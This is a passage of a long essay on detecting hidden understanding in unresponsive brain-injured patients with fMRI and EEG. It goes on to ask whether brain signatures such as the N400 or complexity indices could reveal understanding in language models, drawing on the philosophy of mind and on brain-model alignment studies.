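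Critics objected that the word "tennis" might set off the brain activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that a reaction to a single word should fade quickly, while the woman's activity lasted the whole 30 seconds. They also reported that healthy people who heard a sentence such as "The man enjoyed playing tennis", with no instruction, showed no sustained activity in those regions.

In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues gave similar instructions to 54 patients, 23 in a vegetative state and 31 minimally conscious. Five could change their brain activity on request. The researchers then asked one of the five, a young man, to answer questions about his life by imagining tennis for "yes" and his home for "no". One question was whether his father's name was Alexander. He answered five of six questions correctly, and the sixth produced no readable response. Doctors still couldn't communicate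 with him at the bedside.

Someone guessing would get all five answers right once in 32 attempts, so luck is possible but unlikely. The answers also show more than the tennis test, which requires a patient to understand a few words and keep an image in mind. The man also had to know his father's name and remember which image meant "yes".

### Moving a hand at the bedside

Many patients in intensive care are too ill to go into a scanner, but staff can record an EEG beside the bed. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury* (2019), Claassen, Doyle and colleagues tested 104 consecutive patients in one intensive care unit who did not follow spoken commands. Patients heard instructions through headphones to keep opening and closing one hand, and then to stop. Forgacs (2019) explains in *Cognitive-Motor Dissociation in Patients Admitted to ICUs After Acute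 Brain Injuries* that a program then measured the strength of four brain rhythms after each instruction and used each patient's own recording to learn to tell "keep opening" from "stop opening". If the program could do so reliably, the researchers counted the patient as having responded.

Sixteen patients (15%) responded, although their hands didn't move. Half of them could visibly follow commands before leaving hospital, compared with 26% of the others. A year later, 44% of those who had responded could look after themselves for at least eight hours at a time, compared with 14% of the rest.

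These outcomes suggest that the EEG picked up something real, though not necessarily understanding. A brain with less damage might respond more strongly to sounds and also recover better. Forgacs points out that the study doesn't directly show that the patients understood the words. Claassen agreed, saying in the interview *Acute Brain Injury* that nobody knew whether they "completely understand the instructions". The two instructions also sound different, so researchers must check that the program isn't just detecting the brain's response to the sounds.

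The responses were also inconsistent. Of the four patients with more than three recordings, two had eight sessions and two had five. In each pair, one patient responded in only one session and the other in two. Awareness often fluctuates after a brain injury, but repeated testing also makes a false positive more likely. If each session had a 5% risk of a false positive, a patient with no understanding would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one positive result in eight sessions.

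Claassen and colleagues allowed for this by setting a false discovery rate of 5%, which limits the expected share of errors among the positive results to about one of the 16 patients. Forgacs warns that up to five of the 104 patients tested could still be false positives, but this seems too pessimistic, because we would expect five errors only if the test wrongly flagged 5% of everyone who took it. The correction still depends on the underlying statistics being right.

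A mistake in either direction can have serious consequences. Of the 16 patients who responded, six died, four of them after a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

In October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* described a test in which unresponsive patients could hear the effect of their own brain activity. They tried to speed up a series of beeps by attempting to open and close the right hand, or to slow the beeps down by ceasing to try. According to Arab48's *بدون جراحة* (2026), 13 of 41 patients could do this after brief training. The 13 included all eight patients who had shown a response on a separate test. That test may have missed the other five, or they may be false positives. Four of the 13 regained consciousness before leaving hospital, compared with one of the 28 who couldn't control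 the beeps.

Naomi du Bois and colleagues repeated their EEG test over several sessions, with training and feedback. Levante-EMV's *Una nueva tecnología detecta consciencia oculta en pacientes que no responden* (2026) reports that about 74% of the patients could reliably change their brain activity by imagining movements such as lifting a weight. This doesn't mean that three quarters of unresponsive patients have hidden understanding, because the 44 participants included two healthy volunteers and some patients with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. The results suggest that a single session may underestimate what a patient can do.

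### Patients who respond visibly but not on the recording

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data from six centres on 353 adults tested with functional MRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who followed no commands at the bedside, brain recordings showed that 60 followed one. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients who seemed to be in a coma or vegetative state, and the other 32 were minimally conscious.

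Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. The test picked up only 43 of them, though one that detected understanding well should have picked up nearly all.

| Tests a patient had | Responded on a recording, among patients who followed no commands visibly | Responded on a recording, among patients who followed commands visibly |
|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
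| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

The recordings miss some patients partly because the recorded task is harder. At the bedside, a patient has to squeeze a hand once. For the recording, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study detects ‘hidden consciousness’ in brain injury patients* (2024), the patient has to start imagining a movement, stop 15 to 30 seconds later, and repeat this for minutes. A patient who understands every word may get tired or lose track. The centres also set strict criteria to avoid false alarms, which makes misses more common. Even in groups of 5 to 16 healthy people, the recordings detected a response in 70% to 100%.

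False positives alone couldn't plausibly account for all 60 hidden responses. If none of the 241 patients understood anything and each type of test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 16 patients would have tested positive, roughly eight of the 162 given one type of test and eight of the 79 given both. It is much harder to be confident about a particular patient, because the two methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and the proportion of patients with hidden responses ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the two methods measure different things.

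### What a negative result means

When a recording shows no response, a family may want to know how likely it is that the patient understands them. The answer depends on the test's sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the prior probability that the patient understands, meaning that they understand the instruction well enough to follow it. The calculation uses a sensitivity of 38%, measured in patients who could visibly follow commands, and assumes a false-positive rate of 5% and a prior probability of 40%.

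Of 1,000 such patients, 400 would understand. The test would detect 152 of them and miss 248. Of the 600 who didn't understand, it would wrongly flag 30 and correctly give a negative result for 570. So 818 patients would have a negative result, and the chance that one of them understands is

P(understands | no response) = 248 / (248 + 570) ≈ 0.30

The negative result lowers the probability only from 40% to 30%, whereas a positive result raises it to 152 out of 182, or about 84%.

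The prior of 40% is an assumption, and the results of Bodien and colleagues suggest that it could be too low. Of the 241 patients who followed no commands, 25% responded to the test. If the test had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in these patients, about 60% of them would have to understand to produce that result. With a prior of 60%, a patient with a negative result would still have a 49% chance of understanding. But nobody knows whether the sensitivity is the same, because researchers can measure it only in patients who can show their understanding in some other way. If the test detected every patient with hidden understanding, only about 21% of the 241 would understand.

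The false-positive rate matters more for positive results. If it were 15%, a positive result would raise the original 40% to only 63%. One way to measure it is to run the analysis on recordings made while nobody was giving a command, where every positive is false. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* applies this check to published EEG methods and explains that one widely cited result depended on treating trials in the same block as independent. A patient's EEG drifts as they become drowsy, so neighbouring trials resemble each other whatever the patient is hearing. If a whole block of trials follows one command, a program may appear to detect the command when it is detecting the drift.

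### Children who plainly understood

Many patients who understand show no response, perhaps because of brain injury, but Petit, Badcock and colleagues (2020) had similar trouble with healthy children in *Unconstrained multivariate EEG decoding can help detect lexical-semantic processing in individual children*. They wanted a test for children who can't reliably show what they understand, including some autistic children who speak little. They first tried it on 20 children aged 9 to 12 without such difficulties.

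The children heard 188 sentences, each with a short cartoon. Half ended sensibly, as in "The squirrel stored nuts in the tree", and half ended with a word that made no sense, such as "door" instead of "tree". The children silently judged each sentence and pressed a button to answer about once every seven sentences. They were right 97% of the time on average, and no child scored below 90%.

Petit and colleagues first looked for a larger N400 after the odd endings. It was clear in the group average, but only 8 of the 20 children showed it individually. They then trained a program on each child's EEG to tell sensible endings from odd ones, using every electrode and the whole second after the last word began. Each last word occurred once in a sensible sentence and once in an odd one, so the program couldn't succeed by recognising the word's sound. They trained it on 93 of the words, tested it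 on the two recordings of the remaining word, and repeated this for all 94.

A child counted as showing a response if the program did better than in 95% of runs on the same data with the labels shuffled. This happened for 13 of the 20 children. Two others had shown an N400, so five children understood the sentences but showed neither response.

The program did better than the N400 analysis partly because it didn't require a response to appear at a set time or place. Some children's brains distinguished the endings after about 200 milliseconds and others much later, and the electrodes that picked up the difference also varied. In an earlier experiment, Petit and colleagues had detected a response in 88% of children. Those children had to count the odd sentences, which may have kept their attention better. So the detection rate may depend on how engaging the task is as well as on what the children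 understand.

### Why the inference works

Brain activity recorded after an instruction can be good evidence that a patient understood it, because researchers can draw on what they know about other people. The patient has a human brain and usually understood speech before the injury. Healthy volunteers show the expected activity when they follow the instruction, and they can confirm afterwards that they followed it. If the same instruction produces the same activity in a patient, the patient most likely followed it too.

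The evidence of understanding is that the brain activity starts when someone asks for it, continues until they say to stop, and changes when they ask for something else. The activity alone isn't enough, because someone daydreaming about tennis would also activate the supplementary motor area. In Claassen's EEG test, the program only has to find a consistent difference between a patient's responses to two instructions, and doesn't look for a particular pattern known from healthy people.

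Imagining something on instruction is therefore a kind of behaviour, which researchers read from the brain because the patient can't move. Monti's patient took a very short version of Turing's proposed written test, answering by imagining tennis or his home instead of typing. If he had been able to move two fingers, one for "yes" and one for "no", he could have given the same evidence without a scanner. These studies strongly support using brain recordings to get answers from people who have no other way to give them. They provide much less evidence about whether a recording can show understanding in someone who isn't trying to answer.

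A passive response to words is weaker evidence. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who covertly follow commands from those whose brains process language without evidence of conscious processing. *Can she hear me?* recounts a 2005 finding by Schiff and colleagues that speech activated brain networks in minimally conscious patients much as it did in healthy people. This shows that much of the brain's language system still works, but not that the patient understood what someone said, since even the N400 can occur in response to a word that a healthy person doesn't notice.

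Passive responses don't require the patient to remember an instruction or keep up an effort, so researchers can look for them in patients who tire quickly. Researchers learn what to look for by studying people who can answer, but those findings apply imperfectly to an injured brain, where the expected activity may be weaker or in a different place. There is no comparable group of machines to study.

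## Does a neural signature mean anything outside a brain?

Researchers who want to find an N400 in a language model first have to decide what would count as one. They could mean any of three things:

| What "N400" may refer to | In a human reader | In a computer |
|---|---|---|
| A physical signal | A negative voltage at the scalp | Impossible without rows of neurons |
| A pattern in the brain | A response about 400 milliseconds after a word, towards the back of the head | No reason to expect it |
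| A causal role | A step that retrieves a word's meaning, or corrects a prediction | Possible |

A computer lacks the rows of parallel neurons that produce the voltage. The timing depends on how fast neurons pass signals. A language model can do the same calculations on a laptop or, much faster, in a data centre, so a delay of 400 milliseconds on one machine would be a different delay on the other. A computer also has no location equivalent to "towards the back of the head".

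A causal role is what a process responds to and what it does in turn. It can be described without mentioning neurons, so a computer could retrieve a word's meaning or correct a prediction. But an engineer would check whether it did so by examining the program and the numbers inside it, and would have no use for an EEG.

Researchers have good evidence about the voltage and its timing because they have recorded both in people who could also show what they understood, but that evidence is about brains. If they describe the signal broadly enough that a machine could have it, such as by its causal role, most of that evidence no longer applies. They can only infer a causal role from scalp recordings, and they still disagree about what the N400's role is.

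A loose description may also fit machines that plainly don't understand. If the role is simply to respond more strongly to less expected words, a program that only counts which words follow which would qualify, since it can calculate that "socks" is less likely than "butter" after "with".

Exhaust fumes are a reliable sign that a petrol engine is running, but their absence doesn't show that an electric car is switched off. This is obvious because we know that an electric motor can also turn wheels. It is less clear whether understanding is like turning wheels, which very different machinery can do, or like digestion, which requires particular chemicals.

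### Replacing neurons with chips

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is one particular physical state of the brain. If pain were a certain state of human neurons, an octopus could feel pain only if its very different nervous system could be in that same state. Putnam thought it more plausible that people and octopuses can both feel pain because their nervous systems are organised in similar ways. This idea, called multiple realizability, is one of the main reasons for accepting functionalism. It doesn't imply that every material can support a mental state. Octopuses have neurons too, so the example gives only limited support to claims about silicon.

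The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues for silicon directly. His thought experiment runs roughly as follows:

1. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the chemical and electrical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and turn its output back again.
2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, so they no longer need converters between them.
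3. The surgeon continues until chips have replaced every neuron, with converters only where the system connects to the body.

Every step preserves what Chalmers calls your functional organisation, which consists of the parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and outside inputs. Your behaviour therefore stays the same.

Suppose that the silicon version has no conscious experience. Either your experience vanished suddenly when the surgeon replaced some particular neuron, or it faded. Chalmers finds a sudden loss very implausible, because swapping one neuron back and forth would then switch experience on and off. If it faded, at some stage you would watch a basketball game, praise the players' bright red uniforms and sincerely judge that you were seeing bright red, while actually experiencing a dull pink. You would be rational and conscious but wrong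 about everything you were experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that your experience wouldn't change, though he accepts that his argument isn't a proof.

The EEG would change, however. Suppose your N400 starts at 5 microvolts and the surgeon replaces neurons evenly across the cortex. An EEG measures the combined electrical effects of many cells' membranes, and the chips have no membranes. The N400 would fall to roughly 2.5 microvolts with half the neurons replaced, and to zero by the end. An examiner who trusted the EEG would conclude that you had gradually stopped understanding language, even though you would still say that eggs don't eat toast and pass a quiz on a novel you had just read.

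The thought experiment makes a stronger case that understanding survives than that experience does. You still understand on an ability-based account because you can still do everything you could do before, and on a model-based account because the operation preserved the organisation of your internal models. Only someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience also needs Chalmers's argument about the basketball game.

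In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) collects several objections to the argument. Ned Block objects that it assumes its conclusion. If experience does depend on the material, it would change as the chips went in, and the person might not notice, because people aren't always aware of changes in their experience. Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that a system with silicon parts would behave exactly the same. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons by spreading freely through cell membranes. A chip would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Some of a neuron's spikes may also protect the cell from harmful chemicals, in which case its signalling partly serves to keep it alive.

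Chalmers can reply that anything that affects the brain's processing is part of its functional organisation, so the surgeon must copy it too. He says this about glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell. But the more the surgeon has to copy, the less sure we can be that silicon could do it. The electric fields that produce the EEG may also influence how neurons fire, and if they do, a chip that produced no field wouldn't be an exact replacement. The EEG signal can vanish without affecting anything else only if these fields have no important effects.

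Even if Chalmers is right that silicon is no obstacle in itself, his argument doesn't show that any existing language model understands. It concerns a machine that copies a person's brain neuron by neuron. Language models are organised differently, and the argument leaves open whether they have the organisation that understanding requires.

### Who thinks biology is necessary, and for what

Searle concludes from the Chinese Room that understanding itself requires more than running a program. He attributes it to the brain's "causal powers" and compares it to lactation and photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without producing any milk or sugar. He allows that some other material might have the same powers, and regards that as a question for experiment. But he never identifies the powers, so nobody can say what the experiment should look for.

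Havlík (2023) argues in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* that technology has refuted Searle. Searle argued that computers would need enormous geometrical calculations to recognise a face, while people need only a glance, and he took this as a sign that some of the brain's abilities were specifically biological. Neural networks now recognise faces on ordinary computers, which shows that Searle was wrong to tie face recognition to biology. This is a weaker reply to his claim about understanding, because the Chinese Room already supposes that a machine performs perfectly, and Searle denies that performance is enough for understanding.

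Whether the comparison with photosynthesis is fair depends on what kind of thing understanding is. Simulating a rainstorm doesn't produce rain, but some processes, such as calculation, do happen when a computer simulates them. Seth, whose main argument is about consciousness, thinks intelligence is more like calculation because it is mainly about what a system does. He says that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, and that computers do play chess, even if they lack a humanlike understanding of the game.

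That argument starts from the observation that brains lack a computer's sharp division between software and hardware. A neuron's activity alters its connections and chemistry, which in turn alter its activity. The cell also keeps rebuilding itself, which a computer doesn't do. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive in this sense, though he doesn't claim to have shown that a conscious machine is impossible.

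Block's argument in a 2025 paper is also about consciousness. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he distinguishes the brain's computations from the biological processes that carry them out, and suggests that consciousness may require those processes. One candidate is the chemical signalling at most connections between neurons. It lets one neuron inhibit another, but Block admits that electrical connections can do this too. The post objects that he has found no mechanism that only biology could provide. Any process he names will have causes and effects, and something else might be able to play the same role.

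Block's position here is about consciousness, so it is compatible with his 1981 claim that it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians with unfamiliar mental processes were intelligent. People who cite him or Seth against machine understanding therefore need a further premise, that nothing can understand without being conscious.

In *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, Pepperell (2022) defends a version of that premise for the kind of understanding people have. One of his examples is a puzzle where you have to find a word that goes with three others. Given "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", you may try several words before "cheese" suddenly connects them and you feel a small burst of pleasure. Pepperell proposes that this experience helps people understand, because the prospect of pleasure motivates them to keep searching and consciousness lets them hold different ideas in mind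 together while they see how they are related.

Pepperell uses this to explain part of why the AI systems of the time did badly on hard or unfamiliar cases. If a lack of consciousness were the whole explanation, systems without it should have continued to do badly. But GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at games without instructions, and few people would accept on this evidence that it is conscious. The success of one system can't rule out consciousness as part of the explanation. Pepperell may also be right that human understanding feels like something, but this doesn't show that the feeling enables people to handle hard or unfamiliar cases.

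*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) defends the opposite view, that meaning has a structure that doesn't depend on anyone's experience of it. For example, when the mathematician Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group, it involved many relationships that nobody, including Galois, had yet thought about. The paper argues that a language model can respond to such structure without being conscious of it, and that this is genuine understanding. It accepts Searle's claim that nothing in his room understands Chinese, but attributes this to the primitive rulebook, which contains no model of how meanings are related.

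The example of Galois shows that there can be something to understand before anyone is conscious of it, but not that something without consciousness can understand it. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also argue that meanings combine in similar patterns in human language and in text from language models, and that the mathematics of quantum theory describes these patterns well. But a model trained on human writing might reproduce them whether or not it understood the writing.

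Anders Søgaard, cited by Havlík, makes a better argument by observing that people can understand language unconsciously. If so, awareness can't be part of what it is to understand. An opponent can answer that this happens only in people who are conscious of other things, which leaves open whether a system with no experience at all could understand. But the ability-based and model-based accounts define understanding without mentioning experience, and anyone who adds experience as a requirement should explain what it contributes.

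### When only some materials will do

Functionalists can also hold that biology matters in practice. According to Chalmers's principle, two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only certain materials to have the organisation that consciousness requires, and silicon might not be one of them. Understanding could also require an organisation that only certain materials can have.

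Some silicon devices depend on their material in a similar way. Seth describes experiments from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson configured chips for various tasks using a process modelled on evolution. Some of the resulting designs relied on a component's distance from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Copying the circuit diagram onto another chip might not have reproduced the first chip's behaviour. Engineers normally take great care to prevent this, so that a program gives the same results on any working computer. Brains evolved without pressure to keep their organisation separate from their material.

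Researchers can partly test how separate a system's high-level behaviour is from its low-level details. Seth describes measures of whether those details improve predictions of the behaviour. If you know which program a working computer is running and what data it has, knowing the exact voltage in each transistor doesn't help you predict its output. If low-level details likewise added nothing to predictions from some high-level description of the brain, another material that fitted the description should do just as well. If chemical details kept improving the predictions, there would be more reason to think that the material matters.

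In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes one kind of biological naturalist as holding that familiar computers can't achieve some crucial function. Applied to understanding, this view is easier to test than Searle's. If computers lack a function that understanding requires, there should be something that people who understand can do and computers can't, and each new task that computers manage leaves fewer candidates for what that is. EEG still has no special importance on this view, because a machine only has to match the function.

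### A measure without a particular wave

One way around the dilemma might be a measure that doesn't depend on any particular wave or brain region. In 2013 Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced such a measure, the perturbational complexity index. They disturbed the brain with a magnetic pulse and calculated how complicated its response was:

1. A coil on the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the brain.
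2. An EEG records the response, and the researchers repeat the pulse many times to separate what it caused from other activity.
3. They write the result as a grid, with a 1 wherever a part of the brain responded at a given moment and a 0 wherever it didn't.
4. A program measures how far it can compress the grid by finding sequences that repeat earlier ones.

Suppose that the grid covers only four regions at four moments:

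| Region | Uniform response | Varied response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0110 | 0110 |
| B | 0110 | 1001 |
| C | 0110 | 1100 |
| D | 0110 | 0101 |

Joining the rows gives two strings of 16 digits, each with eight 1s. The program reads along each string and ends a piece as soon as it contains a sequence that hasn't occurred before. The uniform response breaks into 0, 1, 10 and 011001100110, where the last piece is a repetition that ends only because the string does. The varied response breaks into 0, 1, 10, 100, 111, 000 and 101. It is harder to compress because it has seven pieces instead of four. The actual index uses much larger grids and adjusts for their size and for the share of 1s.

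A high value requires the effects of the pulse to spread widely and to differ from place to place. The value is low if only one region responds, because a grid of mostly 0s compresses easily, or if every region responds in the same way, because the rows repeat each other. Pepperell reports that the index reliably distinguished levels of consciousness, including in people with severe brain damage, and that values below a threshold indicated unconsciousness.

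Even in people, the index doesn't measure understanding. Someone who knows no Chinese stays conscious when she hears it, so her index should stay high even though she doesn't understand it. If understanding requires consciousness, the index could at most test for that requirement.

It is also unclear how to apply it to a computer, because a researcher could disturb either the chip or the program, and the two could give opposite answers. Suppose a careful clerk is using a pencil and the formula in EQUATION to calculate how far an object falls. If you jog his elbow, he corrects the smudge and the calculation doesn't change, but if you change a digit on his page, every later result that depends on it changes too.

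The same goes for a language model. If a pulse flips a single stored digit on the chip, error-correcting memory may restore it at once, and this brief, simple response would give a low value. A larger pulse might crash the computer, which would give a low value for a different reason. If the researcher instead changes a number in the model's internal activity, the change can spread to thousands of other numbers in different ways and give a high value.

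The value for the program should be the same on any computer that runs it correctly, while the value for the chip could vary with the hardware. Choosing between them means taking a side on the question the test was supposed to help answer. Functionalists would choose the program, because they think its organisation is what matters. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts physically affect one another, would examine the chip. A magnetic pulse to the head doesn't require this choice if Seth is right that the brain has no separate program to disturb.

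Researchers usually interpret a complex brain response as a sign of complex information processing, but Pepperell thinks it could equally reflect how the brain organises its use of energy. A program-level test would ignore energy, so on his interpretation it might leave out the property that made the index work in people.

Researchers who chose the program would still have to decide what counts as a region and a moment. They could treat each layer or each unit of the network as a region, and they could record its activity after every calculation or after every word. These choices would change the value, so the threshold from human brains would no longer apply. Some programs, such as ciphers, would also score high without understanding anything. In a good cipher, changing one digit of the message changes about half the digits of the coded version, in a pattern that is very hard to compress.

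### Missing and copied signatures

In the example of a patient with a 40% chance of understanding an instruction, the lack of a brain response lowered the chance to 30%. It did so because a patient who understood was more likely to show the response than one who didn't. The lack of an N400 from a computer has no such effect. A computer that understood wouldn't produce one, and neither would a computer that didn't. With U for understanding, the formula is

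P(U | no N400) = (1 × 0.4) / (1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.4

so the recording leaves the probability exactly where it was. Doctors can draw conclusions from a patient's recording because the patient has a human brain, and that is the assumption that fails here.

A copied signature can be just as uninformative. An engineer could fill a plastic head with salt water and wire it to produce a perfect N400 whenever a word was improbable. An EEG cap would record the signal, but nobody would think the head understood sentences. The engineer could attach the wires to any program, so the signal would be equally likely whether or not that program understood.

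The case is slightly different if a machine develops a brain-like response that nobody built into it. A network trained only to answer questions about stories might process words in stages that resemble those in a human reader. This could be some evidence that it had arrived at a similar method. The evidence would be stronger if the stages closely matched in what they did and if networks that don't understand rarely developed them. Stages that appear in any network trained on text would be very weak evidence.

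Nobody can yet measure that frequency, or any other error rate for language models, because people don't agree on which of them, if any, understand. Simple programs such as LOOK-UP are too different from language models to stand in for them. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi cite Roger Penrose, who thinks understanding requires awareness, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who suggests we should stop talking about "fake understanding" until someone can tell it from the real thing. Penrose would count a fluent answer from an unconscious language model as a false alarm, while Agüera y Arcas might count it as a correct detection.

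Behavioural tests also lack machines whose understanding is agreed on, but they depend on them less. An examiner can test whether a machine solves new problems in contract law by giving it some and counting its successes, without first deciding whether it understands. Under the behavioural inference principle, she can attribute understanding to the machine if doing so helps predict the results. She can't use a brain signature in the same way until someone has shown that it predicts something about machines.

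### Looking for computations

Scientists can still use what they have learned from brains without looking for a brain signal. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed assessing AI systems for consciousness using scientific theories of it. They identified the computations that are important under each theory and turned them into a list of 14 "indicator properties". Researchers can examine a system's design and workings for each property, and a system that has more of them is a better candidate for consciousness.

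Several of the indicators come from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all of them. The brain does this partly through long-range connections between neurons, but the indicators don't mention neurons. They are specialised parts, a workspace with limited capacity that makes the parts compete, and a way of making the workspace's contents available to all of them.

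This approach looks for the causal role without requiring the signal or the brain pattern. It also avoids a weakness of behavioural tests, since a system trained on human conversation can talk about its feelings without having the indicators. But as Seth notes, Butlin, Long and colleagues assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and they say that their conclusions depend on this assumption. If Seth is right that consciousness requires life, a computer could have all 14 properties without being conscious.

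A milder form of the dilemma also applies to global workspace theory. The evidence for the theory comes mostly from human brains, so researchers have to choose how much detail to keep when they define a workspace that a machine could have. If they keep too little, even an office has something like a workspace when its specialised departments compete for space in a short weekly email to all staff. If they keep too much, only brains will qualify. Experiments on people can't settle where to draw the line, because human brains have both the general organisation and the biological details.

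Researchers could use the same method for understanding. Casto and colleagues hypothesise that deep understanding needs brain regions beyond the language system. This suggests a property that doesn't depend on anatomy, which is that a system builds a model of the situation from the words of a story and uses that model to answer questions. If a machine's internal activity represents a cup as being on a table, researchers could change that part of the activity so that it represents the cup as being on the floor. If the machine's answers about where the cup is and how someone could reach it then changed accordingly, that would be evidence that it was using such a model.

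## Comparing language models with brain recordings

Researchers can compare a language model with a brain by giving the model and a person the same story, then testing whether the numbers inside the model predict the person's brain activity. They don't need to look for an N400 in the machine, which can't produce such voltages, because only the person's brain activity is recorded. If the prediction succeeds, it can seem to show that the model is doing something like what the person does when she understands the story.

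### Predicting a brain from a model

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A person reads or hears a text while researchers record her brain activity with EEG, functional MRI or another method.
2. The researchers run the same text through the model and save the activity of one of its layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 that many of these studies use, a layer produces 1,600 numbers for each word or piece of a word. A functional MRI measurement often covers several words, so researchers add up or average their numbers, or keep only the last word's.
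3. They fit a regression to most of the recording, as in the audiobook experiments with EEG, but now each of the model's numbers gets its own weight for each place in the brain.
4. They use these weights to predict the part of the recording they held back, and correlate the prediction with what the brain actually did.
5. They compare this score with the noise ceiling, which is the best score that such noisy data allow.

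The fourth step is essential. One widely used experiment recorded brain responses to only 384 sentences, so a regression with 1,600 weights could fit them perfectly even if the language model's numbers were random. Most researchers now use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and test it only on data that wasn't used to fit it.

To estimate the noise ceiling, researchers measure how consistent the brain data are, for example by comparing two brain recordings made during the same story. If the two recordings correlate at 0.30 and the model's predictions correlate with the brain data at 0.15, the model has reached half the ceiling. A very low ceiling can make a poor score look good, since 0.04 is 80% of 0.05. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, therefore rejects any ceiling below 0.10.

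In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues applied the method to 43 models and three sets of recordings. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) recount the results in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it accounted for all the variation the noise ceiling allowed. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict the recordings better. Even untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took the first two results as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and the third as a sign that the design of these networks might itself be somewhat brain-like.

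Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2022 that taking context into account helped predict brain activity. GPT-2 gives "bank" different numbers in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about money, while GloVe, an older program, always gives it the same ones. According to Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, GPT-2's numbers predicted activity at more electrodes than GloVe's did, but GloVe's still predicted activity at many of them.

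### Surprisal and the size of the N400

A simpler comparison uses only surprisal, −log p(word | context), which measures how unexpected a word is. The Leuven group used this measure in its experiment with the Frisian story. Suppose that after "The bill was due at the end of the", a model gives "month" a probability of 0.5 and "hour" 0.01. With natural logarithms, their surprisals are 0.69 and 4.61. If the model splits a word into pieces, researchers add the pieces' surprisals. If "un" has a probability of 0.1 and "button" has a probability of 0.2 after "un", the surprisal of "unbutton" is 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91.

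*So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) tested how well surprisal from eight models predicted the size of people's N400s. Surprisal from seven of them was a significant predictor, and surprisal from GPT-3, the strongest text generator of the eight, improved the prediction most. Surprisal also predicted the N400 better than the usual human measure of predictability, the share of people who choose a given word when asked to complete the sentence. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) ran the sentences from eleven earlier experiments through two older networks. In most cases, when surprisal differed significantly between two kinds of sentence, so did the N400.

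Sentences with reversed roles, such as those about waitresses and customers, are among the hardest to explain because people find the reversed verb much less likely, yet the N400 barely changes. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) tries to explain this by dividing surprisal into one part that drives the N400 and another that drives the later P600. Using probabilities from GPT-2, it correctly predicted a P600 for reversed roles, but also an N400 effect that people didn't show. The paper attributes this error to GPT-2 underestimating how surprising people find the reversed sentences.

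A model that fully captured who had served whom would assign very high surprisal to the verb when the roles were reversed. Its total surprisal would then predict the N400 in these sentences less well than that of a cruder model that only captured the association between waitresses, customers and serving. So a closer match to the N400 doesn't necessarily mean better understanding.

### Infants and word vectors

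The computer scientist Alona Fyshe has used brain recordings to study whether AI understands language. In a talk reported by the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), she said that we need to compare what an AI system does with what people do when they understand. In one study, she and her colleagues recorded the EEG of nine- and twelve-month-old babies while playing them single words, such as "banana" and "spoon".

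Saha (2021), in *Insights into Early Word Comprehension*, a thesis that Fyshe supervised, explains the method. The regression ran in the opposite direction, from the EEG to the 300 numbers with which word2vec represents each word. The researchers then took two words at a time and checked whether the predictions fitted better the right way round than when swapped:

d(banana, predicted banana) + d(spoon, predicted spoon) < d(banana, predicted spoon) + d(spoon, predicted banana)

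Here d is the distance between two lists of numbers. If the left side came to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and the right side to 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, the pair would pass. By chance, a pair would pass half the time. The regression did significantly better than that for both age groups, and it also worked when the researchers trained it on one age group and tested it on the other.

Fyshe interprets this cautiously, saying in *Does ChatGPT Really Understand Us?* (Camminga, 2023) that what a network does "is not exactly what the brain is doing, but it's not completely random, either". She adds that neural networks have never opened a door or seen a sunset, and that many people would doubt whether such a system can understand language about the world.

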